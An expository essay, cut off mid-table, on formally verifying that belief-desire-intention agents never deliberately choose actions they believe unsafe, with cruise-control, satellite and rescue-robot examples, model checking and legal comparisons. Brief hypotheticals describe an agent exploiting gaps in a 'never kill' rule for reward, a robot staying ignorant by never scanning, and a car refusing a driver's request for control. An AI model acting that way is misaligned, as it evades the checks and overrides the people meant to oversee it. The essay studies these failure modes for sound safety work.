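# Verifying that an autonomous agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe

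## Agents that hold beliefs, and how their programs are verified

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, unmanned aircraft, satellite or search robot, is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. A bad decision can injure people or wreck expensive equipment, so engineers want to establish in advance how the part that makes decisions will behave. Testing covers only the situations someone thought to try, whereas formal verification uses logic and mathematics to show that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property in every situation within the model's scope.

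In *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) wrote a decision-making program for adaptive cruise control, which holds a car near the speed limit and keeps a safe gap to the car in front. The program's one standing goal is to drive at the speed limit. Below the limit, it accelerates on its own only if it has recorded that the gap ahead is safe and the driver is using neither pedal. Even when the driver presses the accelerator, the program speeds the car up only if it has recorded that the gap is safe.

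Such a program must never deliberately choose an action it believes to be unsafe. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argued in *Verifying autonomous systems* that this is the most crucial thing to verify. For the car, this means that the program accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. That belief may be false, so if a faulty sensor reports a clear road, the car can accelerate towards another vehicle and the program will still have met the requirement.

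### Layers, and the step from numbers to beliefs

Many autonomous systems have three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, meaning sensors, motors and propulsion. The middle layer is continuous control, the software that keeps adjusting quantities such as speed and heading. The top layer is a separate decision-maker. In an unmanned aircraft, the control layer is the autopilot. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain that once the decision-maker has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the decision-maker becomes involved again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. In many such systems, the decision-maker takes over the choices of a human pilot or operator, who would otherwise instruct the autopilot.

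Engineers have also built autonomous systems without this division, as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton is a set of states, each with its own equations of motion, and the jumps between states represent decisions. In this design, the decision logic becomes entangled with the equations. Dennis and colleagues point out that this makes the system hard to understand and reuse, and makes it hard to extract an explanation of why the system acted as it did. When the layers are separate, engineers can use a different method for each: formal verification for the decision-maker, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control layer, and trials in real surroundings for the hardware. A proof about the decision-maker alone does not detect faults in the other two layers.

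Control software works with measurements, while the decision-maker works with statements that are either present or absent. An abstraction engine translates between the two. In the cruise-control code that Dennis and colleagues give, the engine compares the car's speed with the limit and records the result as a belief for the decision-maker, which never receives the speed itself. If the limit is 70, the engine adds the belief `at_speed_limit` when a reading of 71 arrives and removes it when a later reading of 69 arrives.

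The cruise-control program can receive three other beliefs in this way: that the gap is safe, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. Its information about the road and the driver is therefore limited to four yes-or-no items, which makes an exhaustive check feasible but leaves much of the safety engineering outside the program. A separate calculation uses the positions, speeds, braking power and reaction times of both cars to determine whether the gap counts as safe, and the program takes the result as given.

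### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Computer scientists call any program that makes its own decisions an agent, including one driven by a neural network whose reasons are hard to read. In this literature, a rational agent is one that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and plans that an engineer can inspect. Such agents are usually built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model.

The model comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987) argued that intentions are elements of partial plans, which shape a person's later reasoning. Someone who has decided to take the evening train no longer weighs up whether to travel. They still have to work out how to get to the station, and the plan rules out accepting an invitation to dinner across town at the same hour. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) writes that prior plans settle practical questions, pose problems of means, filter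 the solutions and guide action. A desire does none of this by itself, since a person can want both to catch the train and to go to the dinner.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the theory into logic and then into software. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, represented the future as a branching tree of possible courses of events and gave intention equal standing with belief, so that it was no longer something to define in terms of other attitudes. Their later paper makes an engineering case for having all three components. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, take air traffic control as their example:

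- The system needs beliefs because no single observation reveals the whole situation. Wind reports come from some aircraft, at some places and some times, and the system has to store them and piece them together.
- It needs desires because it has several objectives at once, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00 and the next at 19:01 while keeping the runway busy, and these may conflict.
- It needs intentions because the world changes while the system is calculating. Recomputing the best plan at every change costs time that the system does not have, and never reconsidering a plan means carrying on with one that can no longer succeed.

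In Rao and Georgeff's system, then on trial at Sydney airport, the component that ordered the arrivals stayed committed to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its slot. A change in the wind was not enough by itself to make it reconsider. Rao and Georgeff also distinguish belief from knowledge. Stored beliefs need only describe the likely state of the world, and they may rest on assumptions that sometimes fail, such as the accuracy of a sensor.

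Proving theorems in the full logic can take an unbounded amount of time, which made it impractical for systems that must act quickly. Working systems therefore kept beliefs as a simple list of current facts and intentions as stacks of partly executed plans. Rao (1996) observed that this had left a wide gap between the theory, where beliefs and intentions were logical operators, and the software, where they were data structures. He proposed AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language with precise rules for how each program runs. Most later BDI languages descend from it, including Gwendolen, the language of the cruise-control program.

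In a program of this kind, the agent believes a statement if it follows from the agent's stored information by the rules of the language. Belief in this sense does not imply experience or understanding. Likewise, an intention is a goal for which the agent has selected a plan.

### One turn of the reasoning cycle

A Gwendolen programmer writes plans, and each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. Slightly simplified, the plan by which the cruise-control agent speeds up is this:

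```
+!at_speed_limit :          trigger
    { B can_accelerate }    guard
    ← perf(accelerate), wait    body
```

The trigger is the event that makes the agent consider the plan. Here, that event is a new goal of being at the speed limit, and `+!` marks the goal as new. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body lists what to do, and `perf` passes an instruction down to the lower layers.

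Suppose the car is doing 60 on a clear road with a limit of 70. The cycle begins with percepts, which are pieces of information that arrive from the sensors through the abstraction engine. Here the only percept is `safe`. The agent then updates its beliefs. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, describes a closely related version of AgentSpeak in which this step adds every percept not yet in the store and deletes every belief the percepts no longer support. Each change counts as an event that may trigger a plan. The cruise-control agent also has a rule by which it derives `can_accelerate` if the gap is safe and it holds no belief that the driver is accelerating or braking.

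The agent next chooses between two plans that share the trigger above. One has the guard shown. The other applies when `can_accelerate` is not among the agent's beliefs, and it only suspends the goal until it is. If the road is clear, the agent selects the plan shown, and the goal of reaching the speed limit becomes an intention. The agent then sends the instruction to accelerate, waits, and repeats the cycle. If it still does not believe it is at the limit, it keeps the goal and chooses between the two plans again. If `safe` is no longer among its beliefs, the removal triggers a different plan, which brakes unless the driver is already braking.

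The cycle gives "deliberately chooses" a definite meaning. An action reaches the motors only through a plan that the agent selected after testing a guard, so an examiner can identify the goal, the plan and the agent's beliefs at that moment for every action. But the language doesn't require the programmer to write good guards, and a plan that accelerated with no guard at all would still run. Larger programs have dozens of plans that interrupt one another, and reading through them is a poor way to find the combination that goes wrong.

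### Always, eventually, believes, intends

Before a computer can search for that combination, someone has to state the desired property exactly. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. □ means "always", at every moment from now on, and ◇ means "eventually", at some moment. These operators can express the two classic types of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in □¬collision (¬ means "not"). A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in ◇at_speed_limit. A system needs both, since a car that never leaves the garage satisfies every safety property about collisions but never reaches the speed limit.

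A safety property fails at a particular moment, so a record of events up to that moment is enough to refute it. A liveness property can be refuted only by an infinite run in which the good thing it requires never happens, because after any finite record it might still happen.

Modal operators add the agent's point of view. B safe is true when the agent believes that the gap is safe, and I f is true when the agent intends f, that is, when f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for it. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the combination with a robot that searches rubble for survivors:

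B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes that the person is free or intends to free them. (In the formula, ⇒ means "implies" and ∨ means "or".) Whether the formula is true depends only on the beliefs and intentions stored in the robot's program as it runs, which a computer can look up, and not on where any person actually is. The verification tool, AJPF, also has operators for goals, actions and percepts.

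The requirement that an agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe is a safety property in this technical sense, because a single such choice violates it.

### Searching every state

Model checking automatically searches all of a system's possible runs for one that breaks a stated property. A much simplified version of the cruise-control agent, with only four states, shows how this works.

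| State | Believes gap is safe? | Action chosen | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | 1, 2 |
| 2 | yes | none | 3 |
| 3 | yes | accelerate | 2, 4 |
| 4 | no | brake | 1 |

The agent starts in state 1 and stays there until a percept reports a safe gap. The property to check is that whenever the agent chooses to accelerate, it believes the gap is safe. The model checker starts at state 1 and follows each arrow. State 1 leads back to itself and to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 4 and back to state 2, which the checker has already visited. State 4 leads only to state 1, so there are no new states to visit and the search stops. The agent accelerates only in state 3, where it believes the gap is safe, so the property holds. The system has infinitely many possible runs, some endless, but every run stays within these four states, so checking the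 six arrows covers them all.

Now suppose a plan repeats the instruction to accelerate without testing the guard again. This adds a fifth state, reachable from state 3, in which the agent accelerates without believing the gap is safe. The checker finds this state and returns the path 1, 2, 3, 5 as a counterexample, which the programmer can follow to the fault.

Checking a liveness property requires a search for loops. The property "eventually the agent accelerates" is false even for the correct four-state version, because the agent can remain in state 1 for ever if no safe gap is ever reported. Proving the property requires an environment assumption, which is an explicit statement about the sensors, motors or surroundings on which the result depends. Here the assumption would be that a safe gap is eventually reported.

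The method as used here requires a finite number of states, which an ordinary agent program does not guarantee because its beliefs and pending events can accumulate without limit. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version of AgentSpeak in which the user sets the maximum number of beliefs, events, messages and plans in progress. They then translated the agents automatically into the input languages of two existing model checkers, Spin and Java PathFinder. If an agent needed more plans in progress than the user had allowed, the verification stopped with an error.

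A translation or a hand-made model may differ from the program that eventually runs in the car. Program model checking avoids this problem by searching the executions of the program itself. Java PathFinder does this for Java. Its modified virtual machine, the software that executes Java code, can return to any earlier choice point and try the other branch. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster could extend Java PathFinder into AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) and check agent code directly. They supply random percepts in place of the outside world. Wherever the code makes a random choice, such as whether the robot detects a survivor, the checker explores both outcomes.

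Verifying a real program is slower than verifying a model of it, because the program contains more and smaller steps. The number of states also grows very fast with the number of inputs. Each yes-or-no input doubles the combinations that can arrive at once, so the cruise-control agent's four inputs give 16 combinations, ten would give 1,024, and twenty would give more than a million. A state also includes the agent's goals and half-finished plans, which multiply the total again. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

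Dennis and colleagues verified an agent that steers a satellite to its place in a formation, and the search grew much larger when they allowed thrusters to fail. With no failures possible, it covered 33 states and took 12 seconds on a laptop. When any of three thrusters could break, checking a closely related property took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes. A stronger property, that the satellite would recover from a break and hold its position, needed extra assumptions about repairs. With those assumptions stated for all three thrusters, the structure to be searched became too large to build in reasonable time, so they checked the property with only one thruster able to fail. That search covered 2,754 states and took nine minutes.

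Verification time also depends on more than the number of states. Enlarging the search robot's grid from 3×3 to 6×6 squares raised the number of states from 52 to 187, but the time rose from 31 seconds to 14 minutes. Dennis and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the interpreter, which was slow at deriving beliefs such as "the area is empty" from the robot's rules.

Model checkers reduce the number of states they must explore by not rechecking states they have already visited, skipping branches that cannot change the answer, and merging states whose differences do not matter to the property. Dennis and colleagues also simplified the satellite's world by letting percepts change only when the agent acts, on the assumption that reasoning takes no time. They then cut down the list of possible inputs by hand and published the list next to each result. These limits restrict what each proof covers.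 For example, a proof that allows only one of the satellite's three thrusters to break does not cover a failure in either of the other two.

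## The argument for making this the central safety requirement

A model checker can establish many properties of a decision-making program, so engineers have to decide which ones matter most. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that the top priority should be verifying that the agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. Their argument has four premises.

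1. No model of the real world is exact. Engineers can keep improving a model but can never make it perfect, so they cannot say for certain what effect an action will have.
2. An agent's choices are easier to pin down, because the decision-maker moves between a limited number of distinct states, which a computer can search.
3. People judge one another's safety by their choices. They accept that someone behaved safely if that person took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they thought possible.
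4. Danger that an agent causes knowingly is a different matter from danger it causes by accident. It may be more serious, and it calls for a different remedy.

They conclude that engineers should verify the agent's choices given its beliefs, and should analyse separately how accurate and reliable those beliefs are.

The first premise rules out proof about outcomes, but not other evidence about them. A company that runs a thousand driverless cars can count their collisions without modelling the world. Fisher is sceptical of another alternative, calculating the probability of harm in advance. In slides for a 2021 talk, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, he writes that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. This is a good reason to distrust predicted accident rates, but it does not apply to counted ones. The first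 two premises therefore show that choices are the part of the system that engineers can prove something about. The claim that choices are also the most important part depends on the other two premises.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster illustrate the third premise with their search robot, which may leave an area after its sensors miss a survivor buried under rubble. They do not count this as an error in the autonomous system, because the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had.

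For the fourth premise, they call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger only because its beliefs were not accurate enough. They write that few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot. One reason may be that many safeguards work by supplying information. Suppose a driverless car pulls out in front of a cyclist. Better sensors may prevent a repeat if the car didn't believe a cyclist was there, but they won't if it did and pulled out anyway. In that case, someone has to correct the car's plans.

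Dennis and colleagues weakened their conclusion between two versions of the longer technical paper. In the 2013 preprint, they call the requirement "the most crucial aspect" of verifying complex decision-making algorithms. In the journal version, accepted in August 2014, they call it "one of the most crucial". The weaker wording allows that other properties, such as the accuracy of beliefs, may matter just as much. It still commits them to treating a program as seriously defective if it would knowingly choose danger in some situation it could reach, even if it has never harmed anyone. In both versions, they also state that the guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects.

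### Where nobody can step in

A bad choice matters less if someone can stop it. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2023) describes a scale of autonomy called PACT, which aerospace engineers often use. Near the top of the scale, the system chooses an action but performs it only if a human approves. One level higher, it performs the action unless the human objects, and at the highest level it acts alone. An operator who has to approve each action can stop an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous one, but at the highest level nobody can, so any check on the agent's choices has to take place beforehand or inside the machine.

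The usual reasons for building autonomous systems are also reasons nobody can step in. Signals take a long time to reach a planetary rover, and links to deep-sea vehicles often fail. Near a nuclear or chemical hazard, no human can get close enough to judge the options. Automated trading takes place in milliseconds, and one person cannot manage two hundred unmanned aircraft at once. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give another reason, which is that some work is too long or repetitive for people to do well. Supervising such work is likely to be just as hard, since the supervisor has to stay alert for as long as the machine runs.

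Even when a human is present, the agent may determine whether they can intervene. Dennis and Fisher imagine a driver in an automated motorway convoy who asks for control back when the car has calculated that handing over would very likely cause an accident. They leave open whether the car should refuse. Either way, the driver's ability to override the car depends on the car's own choice, which is one that engineers would want to verify.

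### The assumption that the pilot means well

Certification is the process of persuading a legal authority that the applicant has identified and dealt with the relevant safety requirements. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information and the means to act will try to keep the aircraft safe. Safety analysts usually take the human's benevolence for granted and concentrate on the machine.

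Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that regulators expect trained pilots, drivers and operators to behave professionally, but that no system requirement spells out what this means. Regulators may also assume that a pilot would never crash on purpose, because pilots want to stay alive. That assumption loses its basis when software replaces the pilot, because software has no such wish unless someone builds in a substitute for it.

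Fisher and colleagues suggest that regulators start from the way they license people and work out how each test would have to change for a program. A written exam works for human pilots because nobody can memorise enough answers to pass without some understanding. A program could store every rule and still be unable to apply any of them, so the examiner has to put it through scenarios or formally verify its decisions. Some human tests, such as checks for aggression or an inflated ego, become unnecessary. Programs also need some new tests, for qualities so common in people that nobody tests for them.

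Regulators have had to assume that human pilots are benevolent, because nobody can search through every decision a pilot might make. For an autonomous agent, the requirement replaces that assumption with a property that can be checked. A model checker can search through every decision a suitable agent program might make, and either confirm that the agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe or produce a counterexample.

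Regulators assume more than benevolence, however. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a wing that comes off in flight. A human pilot notices, although no rule requires pilots to keep checking for two wings. An autonomous system may have no sensor for this fault. Unless its designers give it some way to form the belief that a wing is missing, it can go on choosing manoeuvres that need both wings and still meet the requirement, because it does not believe they are unsafe.

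### Human equivalence

Aviation regulators set a broader target. They approve an unmanned aircraft only if its makers show that it is equivalent to a manned one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster take this to mean that any autonomous system controlling the aircraft must be "human equivalent" or better, which they acknowledge is difficult to specify. They start from the Rules of the Air, the British regulations that describe how pilots should behave.

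They chose three rules, rewrote them as statements about an agent's beliefs, and verified a decision-making program against them:

- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

Translating the rules into logic already involves choices. The written version of the first rule applies only if there is a danger of collision, whereas the logical version applies whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on. The first two rules can also conflict. Near an aerodrome, an agent might believe that it is turning as part of its planned route and that another aircraft is coming straight at it. One formula then requires it to believe that its direction is to the right, and the other forbids that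 belief. The agent can satisfy both formulas only if it never holds all those beliefs at once, for instance because it abandons the planned turn as soon as it starts to avoid the other aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster count finding inconsistencies in the rules as one of the benefits of formal verification.

Three rules are also a very small part of the Rules of the Air. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), which reviews this work, puts their length at about 15,000 words and notes that some passages can be read in several ways. A proof involving such a passage covers only the reading the engineers chose.

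Good pilots also know when to depart from the rules. Fisher and colleagues therefore separate rules from principles, such as airmanship, that apply when something unexpected happens. An unmanned aircraft that is about to crash may have to cross a forbidden boundary around empty land to avoid coming down on a populated area. An observer who saw only the flight path would record a violation, and would need to know why the aircraft crossed the boundary to judge whether the decision was good. Similarly, an autonomous car may be speeding because it has a false belief about the limit or because it believes speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Fisher and colleagues add that German law at the time did not allow drivers to break the limit even to avoid an accident, so engineers cannot decide by themselves which departures are acceptable.

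Dennis and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether a human operator with only the agent's sensor reports would make the same decisions. This is easier to examine, but a human in the cockpit has other information. Fisher and colleagues note that pilots can sense trouble from sounds and vibrations, including some they have never encountered before. A program could therefore make every decision a human would make from the sensor reports alone and still do worse than a human in the aircraft.

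### The comparison with grades of fault

Criminal law treats knowing harm as worse than accidental harm. The Model Penal Code is a template that American legislatures can use when they write criminal statutes. As Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, it replaces vague words such as "maliciously" with four mental states, ranked from most to least blameworthy. The table below summarises how they apply to a harmful result, following the text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, and adds the nearest equivalent in an agent program.

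| Grade | The person... | Equivalent in an agent program | Does the requirement exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | aims to cause the harm | The harm is itself a goal, and the agent selects a plan for it | Yes |
| Knowledge | is aware that the harm is practically certain | The agent selects a plan that it believes will lead to harm | Yes |
| Recklessness | consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm | The agent selects a plan that might lead to harm, and has information about the risk | No |
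| Negligence | should be aware of such a risk | The agent lacks a belief that it ought to have | No |

The requirement rules out aiming at harm even when the agent is unlikely to succeed. An agent that aims to cause a collision believes that achieving its goal would be harmful, however likely it thinks success is.

The requirement does not rule out recklessness, because the agent's beliefs are all-or-nothing. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the gap ahead of a car is too short. The cruise-control agent cannot represent that probability. Its abstraction engine either reports the gap as safe or does not, so whoever set the engine's threshold has already decided how much risk is acceptable. If the engine reports a safe gap, the agent accelerates and meets the requirement. A human driver who accelerated while aware of the same odds might well be reckless.

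An engineer could define "unsafe" as "carrying a risk above a certain figure", and the requirement would then exclude some reckless choices. But recklessness in law also depends on whether the risk was justifiable. The engineer would decide that when choosing the figure, and the model checker would not examine that decision.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognise this gap, and their first item of future work is to verify that the agent never picks an option when it believes another carries a lower risk of a bad outcome. They also want to account for how serious each bad outcome is. This rule would be closer to the standard of recklessness but would still differ from it. If every option carried an unjustifiable risk, the agent could still pick the least risky one, even when a careful person would never have got into that position. The rule would also forbid an option with a 2 per cent risk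 whenever one with a 1 per cent risk existed, even if the safer option was useless. Fisher told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that his group could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or its probabilities, and was still working on combining the two.

Negligence is harder to verify because it depends on what the agent should have believed. Searching the program shows what the agent believes at each moment, but judging what it should have believed requires a standard from outside the program, such as what a competent driver would have noticed.

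Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, contrasts the four grades with a view of blame that is widespread among philosophers and theorists of criminal law. On that view, culpability depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons, and the person's actions are evidence of how well it does. If we applied this view to an agent program, we would examine how the program forms and weighs its beliefs as well as the beliefs it has when it acts.

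### Objections about outcomes

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is hurt just as badly whether the car had a false belief or made a bad choice. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would answer that nobody can guarantee outcomes, and that they ask for a separate analysis of the beliefs. That explains why their proofs concern choices, but it gives the pedestrian no reason to care more about choices than about sensors. If false beliefs cause most accidents, the proofs don't cover most of the safety work.

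Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar position from the law in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that because present AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, the law should hold the people and companies who build and use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without proof of fault). They write that the best justification for considering what a person actually knew or intended is that a harsher rule would restrict people's liberty and deter innocent conduct. For example, a newspaper that risked heavy damages for every honest mistake about a politician would print less of value. This justification fails for programs because they have no liberty to protect.

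Ayres and Balkin also propose that, where the law requires intent, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under this approach, a carmaker could not defend itself merely by proving that its car believed the road was clear. A company also could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

Other writers think intention still matters. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) considers it plausible that makers should face a higher standard of accountability when their agents cause harm intentionally rather than negligently or by accident. It treats BDI agents as the easy case because an examiner can read their intentions from the code. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) draws the same distinction and adds that agents built by machine learning contain no explicit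 intentions to read. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

Ayres and Balkin have the better case on compensation, since the 2013 argument gives no reason to leave a victim unpaid because the agent was "innocent". The distinction between accidental and deliberate danger is more convincing as a way to locate a fault than to excuse it, because an engineer who has to prevent the next accident needs to know whether to repair the sensors or the plans.

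Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, criticizes the proofs themselves. He accepts the first premise, citing Fisher, Dennis and Webster for it, but concludes that people should stop using the language of certainty about the safety of general AI. He imagines an agent with a component that has two possible outputs, "good" and "bad", and always produces "good". Its developers could easily prove this and so claim that the agent has provably good intentions. But the rest of the system determines everything the agent does in the world, so the proof gives no assurance that the agent will behave safely.

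Jilk grants that the layered systems in the 2013 article are better than this, but he thinks they share the weakness. They verify intentions but leave out the hard part, which is how a symbol such as "safe" connects to the world, and he calls the resulting proofs an "illusion of progress". His example is the rule "never kill a human". A program needs some account of what killing is, and a list of methods and weapons will never be complete. If the agent gains some reward by killing, it will find a method that the list omits. Defining killing as causing a death doesn't solve the problem, because the program then needs an account of what "cause" means.

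In the cruise-control program, for example, a proof that the car accelerates only when it holds the belief `safe` would be just as valid if the abstraction engine attached that label to the outside temperature. The best reply is that engineers can check the label separately, by testing whether the engine reports `safe` only when the gap is safe. Jilk concedes that the approach can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain, and cruise control and civil aviation both fit that description.

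Fisher's ambitions go beyond such domains. When Muehlhauser asked whether a logical agent could stay at the top of a system that approached human-like general reasoning, Fisher said it could. He also said that verification scales poorly, so the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible. The 2013 argument is much weaker in an open-ended world, where it gives no method for defining "unsafe". In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop in which both Dennis and Fisher took part, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. They write that symbolic decision-makers are often easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

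### Ignorance, and not looking

An agent that has no beliefs about danger cannot choose an action it believes to be unsafe, so a car without forward sensors would meet the requirement. Engineers can partly fix this by requiring the agent to believe an action is safe before taking it, as the guard in the cruise-control program does.

The third premise of the 2013 argument sets a higher standard, describing a safe person as someone who has taken account of all the information they have access to. A driver who ignores the mirrors fails this test even if they believe the lane is empty. If engineers take the comparison with people seriously, they need to show that the agent uses the information available to it, which meeting the requirement does not establish on its own. Fisher, Dennis and Webster can reply that this belongs to their separate analysis of beliefs, but that analysis then becomes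 indispensable. Dennis and Fisher's 2023 book moves in this direction. It keeps a section on verifying autonomous choices and adds chapters on combining proofs about the agent with evidence about other components, and on detecting at runtime when the system's abstractions no longer hold.

A related risk is that developers could use the phrase "unforeseen consequences" as an excuse. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to ensure that any unsafe situation arises from consequences that the agent did not foresee, but the people who chose its sensors may have been able to foresee them. A developer might still claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm because its particular cause was novel, complex or obscure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting such claims puts responsibility in the wrong place.

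An agent might also remain ignorant because of its own choices. For example, an inspection robot whose goal is to finish quickly might have to stop and switch on a scanner to find out whether anyone is in the next room. If it never scans, it never believes that anyone is in danger, so it can drive through every doorway without breaking the requirement. The law deals with some human cases like this by widening the definition of knowledge. Under the New Jersey statute in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), a person knows that a circumstance exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does. That definition would cover someone who strongly suspects that the room is occupied and decides not to check, but it is hard to apply to an agent whose beliefs have no probabilities attached.

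The cruise-control agent cannot avoid information in this way, because the abstraction engine sends it percepts whether or not it asks for them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster make a similar division for their satellite. They verify that the satellite intends to return once it believes it has left its path, and they treat whether it notices the departure as a question about its sensors. This division stops working when the agent decides when to look. Engineers would then have to state a further property, such as that the robot never enters a room before scanning it. A model checker can examine this like any other property of the program, since scanning is one of the actions the agent chooses.

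## How the requirement is written in logic

The requirement must be written as a formula for a model checker. Several formulas seem to translate the English sentence fairly, but they differ in which agents satisfy them. An agent can satisfy some of them by knowing nothing, and others by never acting.

The starting point is the classic safety property □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Its truth depends on the outside world. In their 2014 paper, Dennis and colleagues therefore replace it with

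□B¬bad

which means that at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. A computer can check this from the agent's stored information alone. They treat liveness in the same way, so that ◇good becomes ◇B good: eventually the agent believes that something good has happened.

### Believing that nothing is bad, and not believing that something is

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, that paraphrase describes □¬B bad. An agent with no opinion about whether something bad happens satisfies the second formula but not the first.

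| The agent's beliefs include | B¬bad (it believes that nothing is bad) | ¬B bad (it does not believe that something is bad) |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing is bad" | true | true |
| "Something is bad" | false | false |
| Neither statement | false | true |
| Both statements | true | false |

An agent that has just started up with an empty store of information satisfies ¬B bad but fails B¬bad. Logicians use "weak negation" for not believing a statement and "strong negation" for believing that it is false. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, build the same distinction into the toolkit on which Gwendolen runs.

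The last row of the table describes an agent with contradictory beliefs. *Verifying autonomous systems* names KD45 as the logic of belief in the BDI approach, which excludes this case. In KD45, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe. B¬bad therefore implies ¬B bad and is the stricter condition. A real program can hold contradictory beliefs, because its store may contain whatever the sensors send. When Dennis and colleagues checked the cruise-control program, they included the case in which the driver appears to be braking and accelerating at once, because a broken sensor could report that.

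Neither formula includes a choice, so both are poor translations of the requirement. If a rock falls onto the road and a car detects it, the car believes that something bad has happened, so □B¬bad is false even though the car did nothing wrong. If a car pulls out in front of a cyclist and expects to hit them in two seconds, it still believes at that moment that nothing bad is happening, and the formula becomes false only when the car registers the collision.

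Dennis and colleagues offer B□¬bad as an alternative for agents that can hold beliefs about the future. This is a single belief, held now, that nothing bad will ever happen. The car that pulls out fails this test because it expects a collision, but any agent with a realistic view of the world would fail it too. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of a satellite that would have to believe it will always stay on its path. It cannot be sure of that, since a leaking fuel line might push it off. Fisher, Dennis and Webster instead verified a property about what the satellite intends to do once it believes it has left the path.

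### The rule that links belief to intention

The same article gives a general rule that connects the two:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

Here φ stands for any goal. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain that an agent never intends a goal that it expects to end in something bad. This comes much closer to the requirement, because it covers both what the agent believes and what it intends. They offer the formula as an illustration, and their English version is clear, but a computer would work from the symbols, which need some repair.

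One problem is the position of □. The formula forbids the intention for ever once the agent has held the belief. If a car believes that overtaking would cause a crash because a lorry is coming, it may not overtake an hour later on an empty road. The formula also has no □ at the front, so as a property of a run it applies only to what the agent believes at the start. Moving the symbol cures both faults:

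□(B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ)

At every moment, if the agent now believes that φ leads to something bad, it does not now intend φ.

The arrow inside the belief causes a less obvious problem. In this logic, "φ ⇒ ψ" is true whenever φ is false. A car doing 60 believes that it is not at the speed limit of 70. If it believes everything that follows from its beliefs, as KD45 requires, it also believes "if I am at the speed limit, something bad will eventually happen". The rule then forbids it to intend to reach the limit. Agents normally pursue goals that they believe they have not yet reached, so the formula, taken literally, forbids almost every intention. Writing B□(φ ⇒ ◇bad) instead removes most of the difficulty. The rule then applies only if the agent believes that achieving φ at any time from now on would be followed by something bad, which does not follow merely from φ being false now.

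The symbol ◇ is also a problem because it sets no time limit and implies no causal link. If an agent expects something bad to happen eventually whatever it does, it believes φ ⇒ ◇bad for every φ. The requirement then forbids it from intending anything, even a goal that would reduce the damage. To avoid this, engineers have to define "bad" as harm that results from φ within a stated period.

Finally, the rule applies to an agent's goals but not to the actions it takes to achieve them. Suppose an autonomous ambulance intends to be at the hospital and selects a plan that takes it through a crowd. The rule allows the intention because being at the hospital leads to nothing bad. It would exclude the plan only if driving through the crowd were itself one of the ambulance's goals. In Gwendolen, a plan can contain actions that are not goals, such as the instruction to accelerate.

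### The language that the model checker accepts

AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, could not read the rule even after these repairs. Dennis and colleagues define its property language in the 2011 paper with a short grammar. A property is either one of five basic forms or a combination of smaller properties, made with ∨, ¬ or the operators U and R. In the basic forms, the name of an agent takes the place of `ag`, and f is a single statement:

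| Form | True when | Cruise-control example |
|---|---|---|
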